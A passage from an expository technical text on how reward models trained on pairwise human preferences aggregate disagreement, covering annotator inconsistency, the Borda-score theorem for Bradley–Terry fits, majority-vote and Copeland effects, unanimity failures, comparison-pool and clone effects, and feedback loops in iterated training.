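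Asking the same person twice is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. We would expect the overall rate of 68% if each person had a lasting favourite in each pair and picked it 80% of the time. Two people with the same favourite would then also agree 68% of the time, so only a disagreement rate above 32% would point to stable differences in taste.

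This study could not measure the extra disagreement, because each person judged answers to their own questions. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is no lower than the repeat rate here, but the tasks and people were different. The repeat rate is based on only 75 repeated judgments, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

People may not notice when someone changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected. This suggests that they had little attachment to their choices, but not that they had chosen at random. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one of two similar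 texts and fail to recognise that text a minute later, especially when the other is no longer on the screen. Some participants' explanations still described the response they had originally chosen.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the annotations used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are not genuine preferences. They describe three other kinds of response. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion, a *constructed preference* is one that someone makes up on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and a *measurement artifact* results from a problem with the task, such as the person misreading it. In PRISM, a data set of rated chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases in which someone had given the identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One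 person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The sample contained only contradictory ratings, so these figures do not mean that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The classification depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Contradictory ratings of a greeting counted as non-attitudes, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about it. Contradictory ratings of a controversial answer usually counted as constructed preferences, though the annotators might have been equally careless in both cases.

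In PluriHarms, a data set from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of these prompts, but their appendix reports different numbers. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing inconsistent annotators changes the verdict on 11.3% of prompts.

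"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues based it on how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of prompts, rather than on contradictory ratings of the same prompt. But PluriHarms was designed to include prompts at many levels of harm, so an annotator who carefully distinguished a mild request from a dangerous one could count as inconsistent. Most of the prompts were also chosen to be borderline, and a small change in the panel can easily reverse the majority on such prompts. The 11.3% is therefore weak evidence about how often careless answers change the outcome in ordinary data.

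A more relevant test in the same paper used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, the maximum, in one wording and 0 in the other. Most people's ratings were fairly stable, but three pairs are too few to show how stable ratings are in general.

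A company could record people's backgrounds and give them to the reward model, but this would capture the stable part of disagreement only as far as backgrounds predict it. In PluriHarms, age, education, politics, moral values and similar traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Much of the variation came from the prompts themselves, so annotators' traits could not have explained most of it. People may also have lasting tastes that their backgrounds do not predict. To capture those, a company would need repeated choices by identified people, like the panel data economists use.

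## Why a Bradley–Terry fit ranks alternatives by Borda score

When people disagree, their pooled comparisons often fit no Bradley–Terry model, but training still gives every alternative a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the alternatives by *Borda score*. An alternative's Borda score is the probability, averaged over hidden context, that people prefer it to one drawn at random from the *comparison pool*, the distribution of alternatives that the compared pairs come from.

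The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters and the number of rivals gives its average win rate against the others, so points and win rates rank the candidates in the same order.

The theorem has five premises:

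- There is unlimited data, so the observed win rates are exact.
- Training can set each alternative's score independently of the others.
- Both members of each compared pair are independent draws from the same pool.
- The data contain each person's own judgment, not a majority vote.
- The loss reaches its minimum at finite scores, or the developer adds a penalty that keeps the scores finite.

The theorem does not assume that anyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

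### The proof

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory applied to AI training, give a short proof. Let $p(y, z)$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins, and $r(y)$ the learned score. With $y$ and $z$ drawn from the pool, the training loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[\,p(y,z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\,\big]$$

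Let $s = \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$ be the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, and let $p$ be the observed win rate. The comparisons that $y$ wins contribute $-p(1-s)$ to the slope of the loss with respect to $r(y)$, and those it loses contribute $(1-p)s$. These add up to $s - p$. The full slope is this difference averaged over all of $y$'s opponents, multiplied by $y$'s share of the pool.

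At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two averages must be equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y,z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The fit therefore gets every alternative's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for an alternative with score $t$. The function $f$ is the same for every alternative, because all of them are compared against the same pool, and it increases with $t$. Since $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, an alternative with a higher Borda score always has a higher learned score.

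The proof shows only that the learned scores put the alternatives in the same order as their Borda scores. The two sets of scores are not equal, and the gaps between learned scores can differ from the gaps in win rate. The proof also depends on the logistic curve, which makes the two contributions to the slope add up to $s - p$. With the normal curve of the Thurstone–Mosteller model, each pair's error would have its own weight in the average, so the predicted and observed win rates need not match.

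The matching of averages is much older than reward learning. According to Halpern and colleagues, it appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating the results of tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, in which case the fit recovers the true order. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues related Zermelo's ranking to Borda's and stated the result in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to human feedback in 2023 and showed that it holds for any kind of hidden context.

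### A worked example

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people rank three alternatives a-b-c, 30% rank them b-c-a, and 10% rank them c-b-a. Then a beats b in 60% of comparisons, a beats c in 60%, and b beats c in 90%.

Two independent draws from the pool can produce the same alternative twice, which counts as half a win. The Borda scores are therefore

$$\text{a: } \tfrac{0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6}{3} = 0.57 \qquad \text{b: } \tfrac{0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9}{3} = 0.60 \qquad \text{c: } \tfrac{0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5}{3} = 0.33$$

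If we fix c's score at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit scores a at about 1.03 and b at about 1.17. It ranks b first, as the theorem requires, although 60% of people rank a first.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 60% | 46% |
| a beats c | 60% | 74% |
| b beats c | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 14 percentage points, but each alternative's average win rate is right. In both columns, a wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, b wins 65% and c wins 25%. The fit underrates a against b, b against c, and c against a. With three alternatives, the errors must form a cycle like this, because the two errors for each alternative must cancel.

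A developer who checked only average win rates would therefore find a perfect match, however badly the model fitted. The misfit does show up in the pairwise win rates, where the loop test from the previous section gives log odds of 0.41 for a over b, 2.20 for b over c and −0.41 for c over a. These add up to 2.20, but under a Bradley–Terry model they would add up to zero. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of that sum would be about 0.44, so chance could hardly explain it. But the test needs many judgments of the same pair. If annotators see each pair of chatbot answers only once, there is no observed win rate to compare with the prediction.

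With only two alternatives, the fit follows the majority, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting*. Fitted to a and b alone, the model would score a above b by 0.41 points. The comparisons with c reverse this order, because b beats c more often than a does. The ranking of two alternatives can therefore depend on which other alternatives are in the pool.

These scores also affect a language model's responses. Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised final training stage that optimally balances a high reward against keeping the model close to its starting point. The new probability of each response is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $\exp(\kappa\, r)$, where $\kappa$ sets how strongly training favours reward. Responses with higher Borda scores therefore gain more relative to their original probability, and a larger $\kappa$ can turn a small difference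 in score into a large difference in behaviour. If the model starts out giving a, b and c equally often, then with $\kappa = 1$ it ends up giving b 46% of the time and a 40%. With $\kappa = 10$ it gives b 81% of the time and a 19%.

### Limited data and unlimited scores

The result also holds for limited data if every pair is compared equally often. The proof then applies directly to the recorded win rates, and the fit ranks the alternatives by how many comparisons they won. However, these rates can differ from the true ones. In the example, with 100 comparisons of each pair, a has a little under a 20% chance of winning more often than b and coming first. With 400, the chance is about 4%.

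The assumption that the scores are finite fails if one alternative always wins. If everyone prefers y to z and these are the only alternatives, widening the gap between their scores always reduces the loss, so no finite gap minimizes it. The same happens whenever the alternatives split into two groups and those in one group win every comparison with those in the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. For example, adding 0.05 times that sum to the loss for the single pair above makes the best scores about 1.07 and −1.07, and the model predicts that y will win 89% of the time. The predicted and observed win rates no longer match, but the order is still correct. In the proof, the penalty adds the same term to $f(t)$ for every alternative, and this term also rises with $t$.

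This version of the proof assumes that every alternative is equally common in the pool. If some are rarer, the same penalty pulls their scores more strongly towards zero, because fewer comparisons counteract it. A rare alternative could then rank below a common one with a slightly lower Borda score. To prevent this, the developer can weight each alternative's penalty by its share of the pool.

### Majority votes and Copeland's rule

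Developers sometimes ask several people about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this because they regard the minority's votes as noise.

After a majority vote, each win rate in the data is either 0 or 1. An alternative's average win rate is then the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins, and ranking by this share is *Copeland's rule*. In the example, a wins both of its contests, b wins one and c wins none, so a now comes first. The 90% majority for b over c counts the same as the 60% majority for a over b.

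The fit needs a penalty here because alternative a wins every comparison in the new data. Adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss for the three pairs gives scores of about 1.76 for a, 0 for b and −1.76 for c.

Small panels may not produce Copeland's rule. Suppose a new panel of three people votes each time a pair comes up. A response that 60% of people prefer then wins the vote 65% of the time, and one that 90% prefer wins 97% of the time. Overall, a wins 65% of its contests and b wins 66%, so the reward model still ranks b first. With panels of five, a wins 68% and b wins 65%, so the model ranks a first.

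An and colleagues try to get Copeland's rule from individual judgments by changing the loss. Their loss levels off when the gap between two scores is large, so widening the gap further reduces the loss very little. They also penalise the square of each gap to keep the scores finite. They prove that for a single pair, the fitted gap favours the majority's choice, but this does not determine the order of three or more alternatives. A heavy penalty keeps all the gaps small, where the loss is almost a straight line, so the fit again ranks by Borda score and puts b first.

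Some voting rules cannot be applied to pooled pairwise comparisons, whatever loss is used to fit the reward model. Suppose two people rank three alternatives b-a-c and c-a-b. Every pair is tied, and the favourites are b and c. If they instead rank them a-b-c and c-b-a, every pair is still tied, but the favourites are a and c. A rule that counts first choices would treat these cases differently, but the pooled comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for each position in a ranking, only Borda's can be computed from pairwise win rates alone.

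### When the reward model cannot set each score freely

The theorem assumes that each response's score can be set separately. A real reward model computes all its scores with one function, so changing one response's score usually changes others. This lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, but it can also break a basic guarantee.

With free scores, the fit never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Economists call this property *unanimity* or *Pareto optimality*. Suppose every annotator has a consistent ranking and prefers y to z. Anyone who prefers z to a third response must then also prefer y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every other response and wins every comparison with z, which gives it the higher Borda score.

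*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) proves that unanimity can fail if the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's features. The proof uses six responses. The version below uses simpler numbers and gives the responses two features, detail and warmth.

Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Suppose 70% of annotators value detail and warmth equally, while the other 30% dislike detail and do not care about warmth. The first group ranks the responses a-b-c and the second ranks them c-b-a. This is the same split as in the previous section's example of tea, coffee and water, where the best fit put adjacent alternatives 0.58 points apart. A linear reward can reproduce those gaps exactly with a weight of 0.58 on detail and 0 on warmth.

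Now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b have 0.01 units less detail than the originals. The copy of c, called c*, has 0.01 units less detail but 0.02 more warmth. Every annotator prefers c* to c, because the majority gains more from the warmth than it loses from the detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But the new comparisons hardly change the weights, which are now about 0.57 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so c* scores about 0.005 points below c.

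The failure occurs because the same two weights must fit all 15 pairs. In 12 of these pairs, the responses differ in detail by about one unit or more, and these pairs largely determine the weights. Since c and c* are almost identical, ranking them in the wrong order adds only about 0.003 to the loss compared with a tie.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the weights to a limited budget. If everyone had the same tastes, training could keep increasing the weights and get every comparison right by a wider and wider margin. Disagreement prevents this, because widening the gap between two responses increases the loss from each vote for the lower-scoring one. Training therefore prioritizes comparisons that are common or involve large differences. A fixed limit on the size of the weights has the same effect, and they show that it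 can lead to the wrong ranking even with a single annotator.

Using majority votes does not solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority choices reproduces the majority's ranking if that ranking is consistent and some linear reward can produce it. But they also prove that any linear method based only on majority choices must sometimes violate unanimity, because the majority choice is the same whether everyone agrees on a pair or the vote splits 51 to 49.

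### Whether the failure carries over to large networks

Unanimity can still fail when the reward function is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. They also prove it for neural networks with one hidden layer whose fixed width is at least two units, provided that the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit. Both results need only two features and three annotators.

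However, the proofs fix the size of the model first and then construct a data set on which it fails. That data set has 112 responses for a polynomial of degree 10, 27 for a network two units wide, and about 1.5 million for a network 100 units wide. Smaller data sets might also make these models fail, but the results do not show that a large network will fail on the data its developers have. If the network is flexible enough to give the compared responses any combination of scores, the Borda theorem applies to those responses and unanimity holds.

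Linear rewards also become more flexible as the number of features grows. With two features, a linear reward can produce any gaps between three responses, as long as the responses do not lie on a straight line in feature space. With 4,000 features, it can generally do the same for 4,001 responses. A developer who trains only the last layer of a language model fits a linear reward, and could easily have more than 4,001 responses. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also train the earlier layers, which makes the reward model more flexible than the linear theory assumes.

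We can't infer from the Borda theorem or these counterexamples how a large reward model will rank responses that were not in its training data. The theorem covers only the responses in the comparison pool, and the counterexamples use much simpler models than companies do. Both also assume that training finds the lowest possible loss, while real training usually stops earlier.

Complete agreement is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A failure would then mean the reward model prefers a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

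Ge and colleagues propose a remedy for linear rewards that makes every unanimous preference a fixed constraint. The method then fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could place there. It guarantees unanimity, but the developer has to know which preferences are unanimous. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data. The paper leaves non-linear rewards for future work.

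Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual loss and change which responses people compare. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same amount. In the example above, a developer would need many more comparisons between responses that differ mainly in warmth. Even with balanced data, the fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

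## How the compared alternatives change the learned ranking

An alternative's Borda score is its win rate against the comparison pool, so changing the pool can change the ranking. In the three-alternative example, b ranks above a when the pool includes c, but below a when c is removed.

This can happen without any choice-set error. Each annotator chooses between the two responses on the screen, and the learner knows which two they were, so $C_R = C_H$ for every comparison. The other responses in the pool don't affect that annotator's choice. They matter later, when the learner summarizes a response's results against many opponents in a single number. The problem also arises when the pairs annotators see are unrelated to their tastes, unlike the menus in the cat and dog example.

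### When the pool affects only precision

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss in a form that shows what the pool does. Let $w(y,z)$ be the share of all comparisons that are between $y$ and $z$. Then

$$L(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\{y,z\}} w(y,z)\; D\big(p(y,z)\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big)$$

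where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the predicted win rate equals the observed one and positive otherwise. Training therefore minimises an average mismatch in which common pairs count for more.

If a Bradley–Terry model is correct, one set of rewards makes every mismatch zero. Those rewards minimise the loss whatever the weights are, so the developer's choice of pairs does not change the rewards learned from unlimited data.

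The choice of pairs still affects how much data the developer needs. Suppose tea is one point above coffee. With 1,000 comparisons of tea and coffee, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.07. If only 10 of those comparisons are between tea and coffee, and the rest are between coffee and water, the standard error is about 0.7. The comparisons must also link the alternatives. If annotators compare tea only with coffee, and water only with juice, the developer can't use the data to place the two pairs on a common scale.

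With hidden context, there may be no set of rewards that makes every mismatch zero. Training can then reduce errors on some pairs only by leaving errors on others, and the weights determine which pairs are left with errors.

### How common the third alternative must be

In the running example, a beats b in 60% of comparisons, a beats c in 60%, and b beats c in 90%. Let $\mu_a$, $\mu_b$ and $\mu_c$ be the three alternatives' shares of the pool. If the developer draws both members of each pair independently from it, the difference in Borda score is

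$$\text{Borda}(a) - \text{Borda}(b) = 0.1\,(\mu_a + \mu_b) - 0.3\,\mu_c$$

Against an opponent drawn from a and b, a scores 10 percentage points higher than b, counting a draw against itself as half a win. Against c, a scores 30 points lower than b. So a ranks first if c makes up less than a quarter of the pool, and b ranks first if c makes up more. This cutoff is the same whatever the relative shares of a and b, because only their combined share appears in the formula. If a and b are equally common, their scores are 0.55 and 0.45 without c, 0.56 and 0.54 when c is a fifth of the pool, and 0.57 and 0.60 when c is a third.

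More generally, suppose a beats b with probability $0.5 + m$, and b's win rate against c is higher than a's by $g$. The order of a and b changes when c's share of the pool reaches $m/(m+g)$. If a and b are nearly tied, a very small share is enough. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with two equally common types of annotator who strongly disagree about two responses. The second response beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons, but the first does about 5 points better against a third response. The cutoff is 3.7%, so raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They stress that this would happen even with unlimited data on every pair.

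The learned order can stay the same across pools even when there is hidden context. If one alternative does at least as well as another against every possible opponent, no pool can rank it lower. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition called *strong transitivity*, which guarantees that every pair contains such an alternative. It requires that majority preferences form a consistent order and that, for any A, B and C in that order, A's win rate against C is at least as high as A's against B and B's against C.

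The café customers who split 70–30 between two opposite rankings meet this condition, since all three majorities are the same size. The learned ranking is therefore the same for every pool, even though no Bradley–Terry model fits the data. But the pool affects the gaps between scores. Tea scores 0.58 points above coffee if customers compare all three pairs equally often, and 0.85 points above if they compare only those two drinks.

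The a-b-c example fails the condition because a beats c less often than b does. Chen and colleagues prove that a failure can be much worse with more alternatives. For any number of alternatives above two, there are preferences with a consistent majority order for which changing the pool can move the majority's favourite to any position except last. For some other preferences, no pool that includes every alternative reproduces the majority's order.

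Shirali and colleagues estimated how often the pool could affect rankings in real opinion data. They took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and treated the possible answers to each question as the alternatives. Starting from a pool in which every answer was equally common, they found that some other pool would change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the pool from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

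These figures are model estimates, because the survey respondents didn't compare pairs of answers. Shirali and colleagues estimated a reward for each answer from how often Republicans, Democrats and everyone else chose it, then used those rewards to calculate win rates. Preferences also vary within each group, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The alternatives were answers such as "very likely" and "not at all likely", which differ in a simpler way than chatbot responses do.

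### Choosing pairs instead of single responses

A developer may not draw the two members of a pair independently. For example, annotators might compare only responses that look similar in quality, or always compare a new model's response with an old one's. The condition for the minimum of the loss is then

$$\sum_{z} w(y,z)\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y,z)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

If the two alternatives in a comparison are drawn independently, $w(y,z)$ is proportional to $\mu(y)\mu(z)$. The factor $\mu(y)$ cancels in the average for $y$, so every alternative is averaged over the same mix of opponents. If the draws are not independent, the mix can differ between alternatives.

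Suppose 80% of comparisons are between a and b, 10% between a and c, and 10% between b and c. The fit now puts a about 0.31 points above b.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted, all pairs equally common | Predicted, 80% between a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| a beats c | 60% | 74% | 78% |
| b beats c | 90% | 76% | 72% |

With three alternatives, the condition makes the size of each pair's error inversely proportional to how often annotators compare that pair. The a–b comparisons are eight times as common as either of the others, so their error is an eighth as large. In this example, a ranks first whenever more than three sevenths (43%) of comparisons are between a and b, however the developer divides the rest.

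Xing describes a similar pattern for any number of alternatives when most votes are close to even. The fit then approximately minimises the squared errors in the log odds, weighted by how often each pair appears. The learned rewards therefore depend partly on how often the developer has each pair compared.

The ranking no longer has to follow average win rates either. Suppose 50% of comparisons are between a and b, 45% between b and c, and only 5% between a and c. Then a wins 60% of its comparisons and b wins 64%, but the fit puts a about 0.28 points above b because it adjusts for the strength of the opponents, as a chess rating would. Nearly half of b's comparisons are against c, which b usually beats, while most of a's are against b.

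The last step in the proof of the Borda theorem relies on all alternatives facing the same opponents. If each alternative has its own opponents, this step fails because alternatives with the same average win rate can have different scores.

A developer can restore the Borda ranking by choosing a pool $\mu$ and giving each comparison between $y$ and $z$ a weight proportional to $\mu(y)\mu(z)/w(y,z)$. This requires some data on every pair of alternatives in the pool, and the developer still has to decide which pool to use.

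### Near-duplicate responses

The pool can also change when a developer adds reworded copies of an answer. Suppose it starts with one each of a, b and c, so b ranks first. The developer then adds two lightly reworded copies of b, which annotators like exactly as much as the original. c's share of the pool falls from a third to a fifth, and a now ranks first, with a Borda score of 0.58 against 0.56 for b. The copies move a ahead of b because they are extra opponents that a usually beats.

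Voting theorists call such copies *clones*, and have long known that they can change the winner under Borda's rule. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to reward learning. They call a method *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two results:

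- The new response and the one it resembles get scores within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the data give the true win rates, because extra comparisons could otherwise improve the scores simply by reducing random error.

The standard fit meets the first requirement in the example above but not the second. The copies reduce c's share of the pool by the same amount however closely they resemble b, so their effect never becomes negligible. In the example Procaccia and colleagues use for their proof, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64%, and c beats a 55%. Initially a has the highest Borda score, but adding an exact copy of c moves b to the top, because b does better against c than a does.

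A developer can merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder, since any rule for merging them needs a cutoff, and responses just on either side of it would get different treatment. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight and minimise

$$-\sum_{y,z} v(y)\,v(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y v(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Each response $y$ is represented as a point in a space $S$ of possible responses, and its weight $v(y)$ is the fraction of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. A response with many near-copies shares its region with them, so each gets a small weight. The second term is the usual penalty on large scores.

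For example, let $S$ be the unit square, with responses at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 2.5% and gives the copy 39.5%. Their combined weight is 42%, only a little more than the original had alone. The uneven split matters little because annotators feel almost the same about both.

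Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. They also show that it ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, which is a Borda score that uses a pool based on the weights instead of the developer's pool.

The result therefore depends on how the developer defines the space $S$. Suppose the only feature is length, and responses a, b and c have 50, 150 and 250 words. If $S$ covers lengths from 0 to 300 words, each response has a weight of one third, and b ranks first. If the developer limits responses to 250 words, c's weight falls to one fifth, and a ranks first instead of b. Halpern and colleagues note that the result also depends on the measure of similarity and on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text. Developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they do have to specify when two responses are close.

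The proof also assumes that similar responses have similar value to every annotator. This may fail if an embedding places two texts close together even though one contains a serious error. For example, medical advice with the wrong dose could look like a near-copy of the correct advice, and the correct version would then get less weight.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but it gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted loss, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same.

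This test was more realistic than the theory, because each description appeared in only one comparison. But no humans took part, and Procaccia and colleagues designed the test so that clones would cause trouble. They say it does not show how common such cases are in practice.

### When the model supplies its own comparisons

Annotators often compare responses from the language model being trained, so the pool of alternatives depends on what that model usually produces. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to give a few kinds of answer, each in many wordings. If 70% of its responses give the same advice in different words, that advice makes up 70% of the pool, regardless of what annotators think of it.

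Developers usually train the model on the pool's results and may then collect new comparisons from the updated model. This can change the ranking between rounds even if nobody's preferences change. If the model starts out giving a, b and c equally often, the reward model ranks b first. With the training strength $\kappa = 1$, the updated model gives c only 14% of the time. If its responses form the next pool, c's share is below a quarter, so the new reward model ranks a first.

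The results of later rounds depend on which model the developer trains from. If each round starts from the original model, the second round yields 47% a and 39% b, and further rounds hardly change this. If each round starts from the latest model, the gains accumulate, and once c has almost disappeared, each round multiplies the odds of a over b by about 1.5. Ten such rounds would leave b with less than 2% of responses, although 40% of people prefer b to a.

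Chen and colleagues studied such loops mathematically. They used identity preference optimisation, a training method that does without a separate reward model. With this method, the new probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\kappa\,\text{Borda}(y)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model that training tries to stay close to. They let the developer mix old and new in two places. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the latest model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and $\lambda$ is the share of the comparison pool that comes from the latest model.

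If preferences form a cycle, the loop may never settle. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability $0.5 + m$, with the last beating the first, and both the original reference and the fixed part of the pool give the three equally often. An even split is then a possible resting point, but the loop moves away from it and keeps oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\kappa^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

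With 60% majorities and a pool taken entirely from the latest model, this happens when $\kappa$ exceeds about 17 if the reference never changes, or about 7.5 if $\alpha = 0.9$. If the reference follows the latest model completely, any positive $\kappa\lambda$ is enough.

Under a slightly stricter version of strong transitivity, the model may lose variety. With $\alpha = 1$, it eventually gives only the top response. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come very close to it if training is strong and most of the pool comes from the latest model. Adding a fixed set of diverse responses to the pool does not remove this tendency.

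To test these results, Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds of training on preferences they constructed from HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings of chatbot responses. Each simulation used four responses to one prompt. For every pair of responses, they picked one rating criterion at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win rate. This produced 118 cases in which the majority preferences formed a cycle and 4,924 in which the preferences were strongly transitive. Raising $\alpha$ or $\kappa\lambda$ increased the oscillations in the first group and reduced variety in the second, as the theory predicts.

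The experiment doesn't show how often real training behaves this way. The random choice of criterion created the cycles, and the simulations updated the probabilities of four fixed responses instead of training a language model. A real model can also change the pool by producing new responses as it learns, which these simulations leave out.

Feedback on the latest model's responses can also improve the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers one response to each of the others, there is some pool of responses for which the learned ranking puts it first. Their proof uses pools in which better-liked responses are more common. A model that already gives good responses more often than bad ones might produce such a pool. In the a-b-c example, the first round of training produces one by making c rare.

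This improvement is not guaranteed when the pool comes from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses of two types, where both responses in each pair come from the original model. In comparisons between the two types, the log odds favour the first type overall, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives the second type a higher average reward.

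## The Borda ranking against average utility

Unlike its Borda score, an alternative's average utility doesn't depend on which other alternatives are in the comparison pool. Average utility is $\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$, the utility of $a$ averaged over hidden context. A developer who wanted to do as much good as possible across all users would rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression would recover these averages if annotators could report their utilities as numbers. A Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons instead gives the Borda order, which may differ from the order by average utility.

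### When the two orders agree

We can split a person's utility for an alternative into the average and a personal deviation from it:

$$u(a,z) = \bar u(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if the deviations are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every alternative. They also assume a technical condition, which any continuous distribution meets.

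To see why, suppose tea has a higher average utility than coffee, and compare each with juice. The deviations for tea and coffee have the same distribution, so tea's win rate against juice would not change if we gave it coffee's deviation. Tea and coffee would then differ only in their averages, so tea would beat juice whenever coffee did. In a direct comparison, the deviations are equally likely to help either drink, so tea wins more than half the time. Tea therefore does at least as well as coffee against every opponent, so its Borda score is higher.

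Random errors of judgment could easily meet this condition. Some dependence between deviations is also harmless. For example, if one customer likes every drink two points more than other people do, the two points cancel in each comparison.

The condition fails when people are more divided about some alternatives than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a case with simulated data, using the numbers from 0 to 1 as alternatives. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a number was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the people got twice the number and the other half got zero. The average utility of every alternative $a$ was therefore $a$, but its Borda score was $a + 0.1$ below 0.8 and $a/2 + 0.05$ from 0.8 upwards. The best alternative on average, 1.0, had a Borda score of 0.55, the same as an alternative with an average utility of 0.45. A standard fit to the simulated comparisons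 learned scores that closely followed the Borda scores.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

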